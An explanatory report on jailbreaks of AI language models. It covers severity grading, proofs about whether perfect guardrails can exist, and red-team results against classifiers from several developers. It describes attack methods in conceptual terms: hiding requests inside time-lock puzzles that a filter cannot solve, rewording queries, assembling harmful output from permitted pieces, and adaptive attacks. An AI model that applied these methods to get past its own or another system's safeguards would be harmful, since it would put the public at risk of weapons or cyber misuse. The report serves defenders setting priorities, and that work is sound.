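# Ranking jailbreaks by consequence: how to set defensive priorities when AI safeguards cannot be perfect

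## What is a jailbreak, and what does a defender have to choose between?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do something its safeguards are meant to block. The models discussed here are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks on their own. Most requests to them are harmless, and developers worry most about the few where a single success could hurt many people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, covers three areas of this kind in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act dangerously on their own. Jailbreaks matter mainly for the first two, where a person wants help that the model should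 refuse to give.

Nobody has yet built a capable model that always refuses harmful requests. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its newest public model at the time, that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on two years of testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried. Jailbreaks still sometimes work on the newest models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a single jailbreak attempt on chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. Those rates are low, but an attacker can try more than once. Developers therefore have to decide which jailbreaks matter most.

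### How a model comes to refuse

A model learns to refuse requests late in its training. It first learns from a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and acquires both useful and harmful abilities. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes two methods that developers then use to curb harmful outputs. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use people's judgements of the model's answers to steer it towards the kind people prefer. Both methods change what the model tends to do without reliably erasing the abilities they suppress, and NIST warns that attackers can later try to recover those abilities.

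Companies therefore put more safeguards around the model. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring in addition to safety training. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. When Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier is triggered, the user gets a notice and a less capable model takes over the request. Access controls determine who may use which version. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Offline monitoring reviews past use for patterns of misuse. It comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it may catch someone who keeps asking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar arrangement of model alignment, blocking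 safeguards and monitoring.

Defence in depth is the security engineering practice of using several imperfect safeguards together, so that an attacker must get past all of them. If three safeguards each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were independent, only one attack in a thousand would get through. In practice the failures are likely to be related, because a request worded to look innocent to the model may also look innocent to the classifier. In that case, more than one attack in a thousand would get through.

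Most of these layers also depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. Davies saw far less progress in defending models against attackers who have the weights.

### What counts as a jailbreak

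In NIST's definition of a jailbreak, the attacker is the model's main user, the person typing the requests. This distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection (NIST says "indirect prompt injection"), which is often called jailbreaking too. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page, and the page's owner has planted a sentence on it telling any AI that reads it to recommend a certain brand of kettle. If the assistant follows that instruction, the attack has succeeded. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single run of text, with nothing that firmly marks which is which.

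People use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and NIST applies the term "direct prompt injection" to users who override an application's built-in instructions. Defenders can usefully distinguish the two by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's rules, and the harm usually falls on people outside the conversation. Prompt injection is an outsider's attack on the user, whose files and accounts are at stake.

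Many applications give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see, though a clever user can sometimes get the model to repeat it. Anthropic excludes these leaks from its severity scheme because it considers them no cybersecurity risk, and it publishes its own system prompts anyway. A single offensive reply also matters little. Davies contrasts a model that produced something toxic once with what his team looks for, which is more like a recipe, a method that consistently yields accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a real attack would take.

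### Three grades of jailbreak

Jailbreaks are hard to grade because many requests are dual use, meaning that they serve both attackers and defenders. For example, a programmer who wants to repair a company's software and an attacker who wants to break into it may both ask the model to look for flaws. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing working exploits. It blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual uses and aims to allow benign uses, such as debugging.

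A classifier makes mistakes near its boundary, so Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary where it also blocks some low-risk requests. These probably harmless requests make up the safety margin, and Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model. In June 2026, the company distinguished three grades of jailbreak by how far past the boundary a technique reaches.

For example, a school might run a homework assistant that must not reveal the answers to upcoming exams. As a precaution, its classifier might also block questions about last year's exam papers, which anyone can find in the library.

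- **Minor intrusion into the safety margin.** A pupil finds a wording that gets the assistant to discuss last year's paper. The classifier has failed, and no secret is out.
- **Narrow harmful jailbreak.** A pupil obtains the answer to one question in the coming chemistry exam, by a trick that works for nothing else.
- **Universal jailbreak.** A pupil finds a form of words that produces the answer to almost any question in any coming exam.

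Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks and some narrow ones, and it rates the narrow ones as typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do. It is most concerned about universal jailbreaks. As of 30 June 2026, it knew of none for Fable 5 and graded every jailbreak of the model reported by then as minor. These included the one that had led the US government to impose export controls, after which Anthropic suspended the model. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the same finding as an alleged narrow jailbreak. The boundary between the grades is evidently open to dispute, and Anthropic has an interest in which grade a jailbreak receives.

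The grades also record only how far a technique gets past a line that the developer drew. A narrow breach can still be very bad if the one thing it unlocks is harmful enough. Anthropic's draft severity scheme allows for this by letting assessors raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique that has turned up a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. To set priorities, defenders need to measure harm as well as how much a technique unlocks.

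### Exposure, severity and expected harm

An exposure is a route by which someone could get help from a deployed model in causing a given kind of harm, whether or not anyone has used it. Help with a pathogen through a public chatbot is one exposure, and help with ransomware through the same chatbot is another. A universal jailbreak opens many exposures. Several unrelated jailbreaks may also lead to the same exposure, so fixing one of them leaves the route open.

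A jailbreak's severity is the amount of real-world harm it makes possible, given who could use it and how easily. Only harm beyond what an attacker could do without the jailbreak counts. If the attacker could have got the same help from a search engine or a weaker model, the jailbreak adds little, however alarming the answer looks.

The basic relation comes from ordinary risk analysis:

expected harm = probability of misuse × size of harm

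Suppose that, within a year, one exposure has a 50% chance of leading to a $1 million fraud and another has a 1-in-500 chance of leading to a $1 billion attack. The expected harm is $500,000 from the first and $2 million from the second. The second figure is four times the first, but a team that judged by the number of complaints it received would probably hear only about the fraud.

Nobody can look these numbers up, because attackers do not report their attempts and the worst events are so rare that there is almost no record to estimate from. Assessors instead rely on features of the jailbreak that they can examine, which in everyday words are its impact, reach and exploitability. Anthropic's draft uses four factors, which correspond to those words as follows.

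| Everyday word | Factor | What the assessor asks | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond tools and information already available? | Size of harm |
| Reach | Breadth | On how many distinct harmful tasks does the same technique work? | Size of harm, and partly probability |
| Exploitability | Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns the known technique into a working attack? | Probability |
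| Exploitability | Discoverability | How easily can an attacker find or obtain the technique? | Probability |

The fit is rough. A large capability gain towards a trivial end does little damage, so Anthropic reserves its top mark on that factor for expert-level help whose misuse would have severe consequences. Breadth belongs partly in the probability column because serious attacks tend to take several steps, and a technique that works on only one of them may leave the attacker stuck at the next. Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse because both concern skill, but a jailbreak may score high on one and low on the other. Capability gain is about skill in the harmful field, such as whether the output speeds up an experienced hacker or only a beginner. Ease of weaponisation is about skill with language models.

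Other groups use much the same criteria. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum's proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Exploitability can also be measured in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testing group FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to break each of four models reliably, and the figure was under $300 for two of them.

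### What a defender can run out of

Skilled people seem to be the scarcest resource, judging by where defences are strong. Davies's team took about five hours to jailbreak a model on a narrow class of biological requests, but about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful subjects. Davies says that time to jailbreak is a rough measure, but a gap that wide within one model suggests that its developer had put more work into the biological requests. He attributes the gains in robustness to such targeted investment far more than to any general growth in models' intelligence. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its safeguards.

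Defenders use computing power to run classifiers alongside the model, retrain those classifiers, and test the system by attacking it. Outside testers also need computing power, and Anthropic has promised some of its own to the US government for testing and research.

Defenders have little time to respond because a jailbreak remains usable until they fix it or take the model offline. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Its fix for the reported Fable 5 technique, including the review and a newly trained classifier, took a little over two weeks, and the model was offline for nearly all of that time.

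Users' tolerance of wrong refusals is also limited, though harder to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that its safety index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get the highest mark on a test of refusals alone. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier that cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version's safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests than before. Tolerance also depends on whether users are told about restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for restricting some AI-development work without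 telling the users affected, although it had expected the restriction to apply to only about 0.03% of traffic.

A defender can use more of one of these resources to save another. Anthropic's broad biology classifier was crude and made the model less useful to biology users, but it let Anthropic release the model weeks or months before its researchers could have finished a precise one. The classifier that blocked the reported cybersecurity technique in over 99% of cases also blocked more harmless coding requests. Even with these trade-offs, resources are limited, so a defender has to choose which exposure to reduce first. Engineers who spend two weeks on a cyber jailbreak can't spend that time on biology, and the exposure with the largest expected harm may be one that two weeks of work would barely reduce.

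## Can it be proved that some jailbreak will always exist?

Defenders would not have to choose which jailbreaks to prioritise if a better safeguard could stop them all. Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible, but this is a judgement that a new design might prove wrong. Several researchers have tried to settle the question mathematically. Their proofs make different assumptions about the model, the safeguard and the attacker, and a proof no longer applies if a defender can make one of its assumptions false.

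### Gödel's theorem and the guardrails

The best-known proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST. In June 2026, NIST announced that he had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, and that some wording will therefore always get a model to disregard its rules. NIST compared this to the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no finite set of consistent rules can prove every truth of arithmetic.

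*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025; published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2026) defines a policy as an organisation's rules about which prompts to block, and the blocked set as every prompt that is unacceptable under the policy. A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. Vassilev treats all guardrails as checkers, from filters on training data to classifiers on answers. His main theorem is that, for any checker, there is a true statement it can't verify, whatever proof it receives. The proof has four steps.

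1. The blocked set is infinite, because anyone can add a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt and get a longer prompt that asks for the same thing.
2. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that prints prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
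3. Suppose that the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. Then a search program could go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts.
4. The search program is short. Only the number n grows, and writing it down takes about log₂ n bits, which is 20 bits when n is a million. So a program shorter than n prints the prompt, which contradicts the statement that the checker has just verified. The checker can therefore never verify such a statement.

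This proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and the reasoning works. But the statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block the prompt without verifying that statement, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the proof. Vassilev concludes straight after the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but no step of the proof supports this. For example, the theorem applies to a system that refuses every prompt, since its blocked set is infinite, yet nobody can jailbreak that system.

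Vassilev adds a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of blocked prompts is then finite, and short programs may be able to print all of them. If so, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt, and the checker is right not to verify it. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem, although the theorem was supposed to show that the checker misses a true statement.

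The link to Gödel is therefore only an analogy when it comes to blocking prompts. Gödel's result limits what a set of rules can prove, but a guardrail doesn't have to prove that a prompt is harmful before blocking it, since it can block any prompt it can't classify.

Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive. Guardrails have to interpret human language, which is ambiguous. In his example, a question about how people break the encryption systems that banks use might come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. An attacker can keep looking for wordings whose harmful meaning the guardrail misses. That is a good reason to expect jailbreaks, but it doesn't prove that every useful system must have one.

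### When a perfect guard is possible

A proof about jailbreaks has to be about a guard's wrong verdicts. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives one for guards that inspect a model's outputs. In the paper, a guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any string of characters, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether an output is forbidden.

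Many important policies are undecidable. For example, a policy might forbid any program that would ever delete the user's files. If a line that deletes the files is added to the end of a program that deletes nothing, the new program deletes them only if the original finishes. An exact guard for this policy would therefore show whether the original ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the exact guard can't exist. Every guard for an undecidable policy gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs, and a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

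Amer and colleagues list exceptions to this. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable. A model that stops at a length limit has only finitely many possible outputs, so an exact guard for it exists in principle, although no single method can build one for every limit. Monitoring is the most practical exception. A monitor doesn't need to predict whether a program will delete files, because it watches the program run and can stop it when it tries. This works if someone has specified the harmful actions, and if the monitor sees every action and can stop it. Those conditions may hold for an AI agent that works on computers the defender controls, but not for instructions on making a pathogen, because the model has already done its part once a person has read them.

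A guard can be wrong about infinitely many outputs and still rarely make a mistake in use. For any fixed pattern of use, a finite list of outputs covers almost everything the model will produce. A guard that judged every output on that list correctly and blocked everything else would let nothing harmful through and would almost never refuse a user wrongly. The theorem does not rule out such a guard, although it may be very hard to build.

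### Guards that are weaker than the model

Developers usually make a filter much smaller than the model it protects, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. The smaller filter might not be able to interpret everything that the model can.

Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, argue that perfect jailbreak classifiers can't exist for all models, whatever their size. They describe the paper as work in progress. Their proof starts from the most powerful model that an attacker can jailbreak, where power includes both accuracy and safety. If a perfect classifier for this model existed, a developer could attach it and have the system decline whenever the classifier detected a jailbreak. The combined system would be safer and no less accurate, so it would be more powerful than the most powerful model, which is a contradiction.

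The proof fails on either reading of its starting point. If the model is the most powerful of all possible models, Rao and colleagues have assumed that attackers can jailbreak even that model, which is close to what they wanted to prove. If it is only the most powerful of the models that attackers can jailbreak, there is no contradiction, because the combined system is outside that group and may be more powerful.

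Their other claim is that a weaker model can't detect every jailbreak of a stronger one. They call a model stronger if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. If the stronger model reads Tamil and the weaker one doesn't, the weaker one can't judge a conversation in Tamil. Rao and colleagues tested this with three jailbreaks translated into Tamil. GPT-4o correctly judged all six replies from two weaker models, but only one of its own three. Llama-2, which knew almost no Tamil, judged none of the nine replies correctly. The test was tiny, and there are two ways around the claim. A small classifier trained for one job may do it better than a large general model, in which case the large model isn't stronger by this definition. The classifier could also block all text in languages it can't read, but then people couldn't use those languages with the model.

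Cryptography gives a more exact version of the same idea. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, rely on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. One kind asks for the value of

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring the number r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n. The puzzle's maker builds n by multiplying two secret prime numbers, and can use them to take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the t squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help.

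Suppose an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove that, for any filter that runs much faster than the model, the attacker can make the resulting prompt indistinguishable from an innocent one. They require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that rejects everything, so the filter will also let the hidden request through.

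The theorem is about a possible model, which Ball and colleagues design to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. They admit that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that a filter built by outsiders, who can't see inside the model, has to work whatever the model is like. That is a fair argument for an outside auditor, but a developer needs a filter only for its own model, which it can inspect and retrain. Still, Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported that a simpler attack inspired by this theory had got past the filters of several commercial models.

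The theorem on prompts would not apply to a more powerful filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude in the later version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, that filtering needs about as much computing power as the model itself and access to the model's internals. This would make safeguards far more expensive, and a filter as powerful as the model might need safeguards of its own.

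They also prove a theorem about filters that check a model's answers, which applies even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem covers only harms that the filter can't work out in the time it has, such as the remote consequences of a complicated business plan. They concede that a filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise in the answer. Much of what developers most want to block, such as plain instructions for a known weapon, may be closer to this easy case.

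### Rewording the request

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) makes a statistical argument about the limits of a model's safety training. It treats a model as assigning a probability to each possible answer. Safety training moves probability away from harmful answers, and an attacker tries to move it back by rewording the request. The paper splits a prompt into a concept, such as making a cake, and a query, which is how the user asks about it. The attacker may change only the query.

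Their theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible.
- Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't eliminate them.
- By changing the query, the attacker can shift the model's probabilities by up to a distance ε towards harmful answers.

A query counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold p. The attacker would then need about 1/p attempts to get one. Under these assumptions, the chance that the attacker can find such a query is at least

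1 − γ × (1 − Φ)

Here Φ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the attacker's power ε and with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The factor γ measures how strongly training has concentrated the model's behaviour in the region too safe for the attacker to reach by rewording. If Φ is 0.9 and γ is 2, the attacker's chance of success is at least 80%. If better training raised γ to 20, the formula would give a lower bound of −1. Since probabilities are never negative, the theorem would then not guarantee the attacker any chance of success.

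Su and colleagues expect harmful answers to outnumber safe ones, because a harmful text can take a great many forms and people can write only so many safe replies. But they assume the attacker's power ε without deriving it from what real attackers can do, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion. A developer could also avoid the result by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which would leave no harmful answers to bring back, or by putting a classifier around the model, which the theorem doesn't cover. Su and colleagues still tried to improve safety training. They changed its objective, and the average success rate of attacks on one standard benchmark fell from 42% to 37%.

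### Harm assembled from permitted answers

All of these arguments suppose that the attacker needs to get something forbidden past a safeguard. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *LLM Censorship* that permitted answers may be enough. Ransomware, for example, consists largely of functions that also have innocent uses. An attacker can request them in separate conversations and combine them afterwards, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time never checks the whole program. This may not strictly count as a jailbreak, because no safeguard has failed, but even a model that nobody can jailbreak is exposed to it.

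This route is also limited, because the attacker must know which parts to request and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that can print the letters of the alphabet. It has supplied every part of every forbidden text, but only someone who already knew the text could arrange them. Assembly therefore helps people with some expertise more than beginners. Defenders can control who has access and monitor users across conversations. They could also limit the model to prompts and answers they had approved in advance. In principle they could then check every combination, but the model would be little more than a large lookup table.

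Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, went on to measure what the attacker gains. They compare the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a harmful question before and after using the model:

leakage = confidence after × log (confidence after ÷ confidence before)

Using natural logarithms, an attacker who goes from 25% to 90% confidence gains 1.15, while one who goes from 80% to 90% gains only 0.11. The same answers from the same model can thus do very different amounts of damage, depending on what the attacker already knew.

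A defender could cap the expected leakage from each exchange, but the total could still grow with every exchange. With a cap of 0.2, ten independent answers could leak as much as 2, and related answers possibly more. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a safeguard that returns a blank at random, just often enough to stay under the cap. If the worst question would leak 1.0 and the cap is 0.2, the model answers one time in five, and innocent users lose four-fifths of the value of the protected answers. They also prove that any safeguard that caps leakage this way restricts what innocent users can learn, most of all when they need the same knowledge as the attacker.

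### From existence to harm

Refusing every request is a perfect defence, so an impossibility result is interesting only if it covers systems that also answer harmless requests. The results on undecidable policies, fast filters and leakage do. Under their assumptions, a defender can't block all harm without losing some harmless use. The defender can choose a different trade-off for each kind of harm, depending on how much the lost answers are worth.

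A jailbreak can also be proved to exist and still be hard to find. NIST notes that Vassilev's proof gives attackers no method for finding one. Similarly, a safe with a twelve-digit code has a working code, but a thief who tried one code per second would need about 16,000 years on average to find it. Jailbreaks have been much easier to find than that, and Davies's team broke every model it tried. But that result applies to particular models, and jailbreaks could become harder to find as defences improve.

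An attacker who does find a jailbreak must also be able to afford it and gain from it. Amer and colleagues express the difference in a simple bound:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that a given use of the model comes from an attacker, σ is the probability that this attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the minimum cost of such an output. Suppose that one use in a million comes from an attacker, that 1% of those attacks succeed, and that each success costs at least $1 million. Over a billion uses, the expected loss is at least $10 million. If the defender makes jailbreaks so hard to find that only 0.01% of attacks succeed, the bound falls to $100,000, although jailbreaks still exist. An existence proof shows at most that σ can't be zero for every conceivable attacker, and it doesn't give a value for any of the three quantities.

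The proofs support planning for failure. In NIST's account, Vassilev recommends that defenders constantly search for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails against what they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new jailbreak take more resources than attackers have. This is good advice, though his theorem doesn't establish it. Defenders shouldn't rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most capable model tested lost only 7.7% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken.

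Planning for failure also changes what a regulator can reasonably require. A rule that a model must never produce a certain kind of harmful content may be impossible to enforce exactly if it defines that content by its meaning or effect. Amer and colleagues recommend instead stating a tolerable error rate, along with the pattern of use and the kind of attacker for which it should hold. A company can then test whether its system meets the rule.

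The proofs set no general minimum on how often attacks succeed, so they are no reason to give up. They are also no reason to treat all failures alike, even though the mathematics of guards counts letting through an insult as the same error as letting through working instructions for a nerve agent. If the instructions would do a million times as much damage as the insult, then, for equal numbers of attempts, cutting the success rate by one percentage point prevents a million times as much damage for nerve agents as for insults.

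## How close do the best defences come to stopping jailbreaks?

Researchers have to measure how often attacks succeed, because the impossibility proofs don't show it. They can run a fixed set of attacks and count the successes, or they can pay skilled people to break a system and record how long it takes. The best defences now block nearly all of the fixed attacks. Skilled people have usually got through eventually, but it has taken them anywhere from ten minutes to thousands of hours.

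### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one for the user's requests and one for the model's answers. Anthropic started with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then wrote many example requests and answers of each kind, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them. When a new attack appears, Anthropic can change the list and retrain them.

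Anthropic first tested a prototype by giving outside testers ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

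Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 4.4% probably understates how often real attacks would succeed, because Anthropic generated both the training examples and the test prompts, and no human attacker was learning from failed attempts.

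In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system designed to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

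The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

### The 2026 successor

The original system's output classifier had a weakness because it judged answers without seeing the requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older design (about 19 per million)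 and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one (about 9 per million). With only two successes against the new design, the difference could be luck, but testers also took longer to find attacks that answered all eight questions. They found four against the older design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the new design, after 100 hours.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older design. To reduce this, Anthropic first added a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it is a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while it writes.

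The final system is 40 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier. If the older design added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final one would add roughly 1% (23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40). This estimate is rough because the models and classifiers changed along the way. In a trial on real traffic, where the system recorded its verdicts without blocking anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic made its defence much cheaper and less intrusive, with no sign that it had become easier to break.

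### What "none found" means

A test that finds no jailbreak puts a limit on how common jailbreaks are, and the limit depends on how long the testers looked. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate. If they find none in T hours, a statistician can be 95% confident that the rate is below about

3 ÷ T per hour

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of work on the prototype or 1,700 hours on its successor. By the rule of three, this means that a universal jailbreak takes at least 1,000 hours of work on average for the prototype and at least 570 hours for the successor. If the testers were equally good, the result for the successor is therefore weaker.

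The rule wrongly treats all hours as alike. The prototype's testers spent about 16 hours each on average. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of continuous work, many people who mostly give up much sooner may never find it, however many hours they spend in total. Skill and tools matter too. Participants in Anthropic's paid testing programme found no jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to every question from an intermediate version of the successor. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

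"None found" therefore means only that the attackers who tried found nothing with the tools and time they had. If the public challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had got through.

### Four models under the same attacks

Companies that test their own systems use different questions, testers and pass marks, so their results are hard to compare. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four companies' flagship models for the testing group FAR.AI. They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,500 ways. A computer chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

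The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Timm and colleagues tried each combination on eight requests per field, dropped those that did badly, and tested the rest on up to 72 per field. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one field. This is a looser standard than Anthropic's, which required an answer to every question.

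| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

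The two models that broke did so easily. More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok, and nearly half were against Gemini. The true figures may be higher, because the automatic grader missed about 24% of the answers that human reviewers judged successful jailbreaks. But FAR.AI didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

The $14,000 figure comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to three in 1,000 might still work, and FAR.AI calculated what an attacker would have to spend to find one. The figure applies only to an attacker who tries combinations at random. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing the prompt based on the model's replies, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the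 best-defended models. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

### The reported jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol

People have jailbroken one of the two models that held up. On 3 August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They don't date the finding, so it may predate FAR.AI's test in the week of 13 July, and it may be one that OpenAI had already disclosed.

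OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing up to then, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Unlike a criminal, AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked.

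The two results are compatible because FAR.AI ran a fixed set of attacks on the finished product, while AISI's experts adapted their attacks to a system that was still changing and that they could partly see inside. The same thing seems to have happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it either, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI had developed one in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version.

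OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With blocking turned off, a model under the best jailbreak solved 83.0% of the tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after further work. That 0% applies only to the one attack OpenAI had found, and even a search this large can miss others. In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI's monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones.

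### How the effort has changed

AISI has tested models from most of the leading developers, so its experience is the best evidence on how defences are changing. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed over seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. The latest models also differed about tenfold between developers, with some taking around 30 minutes to break and others around five hours.

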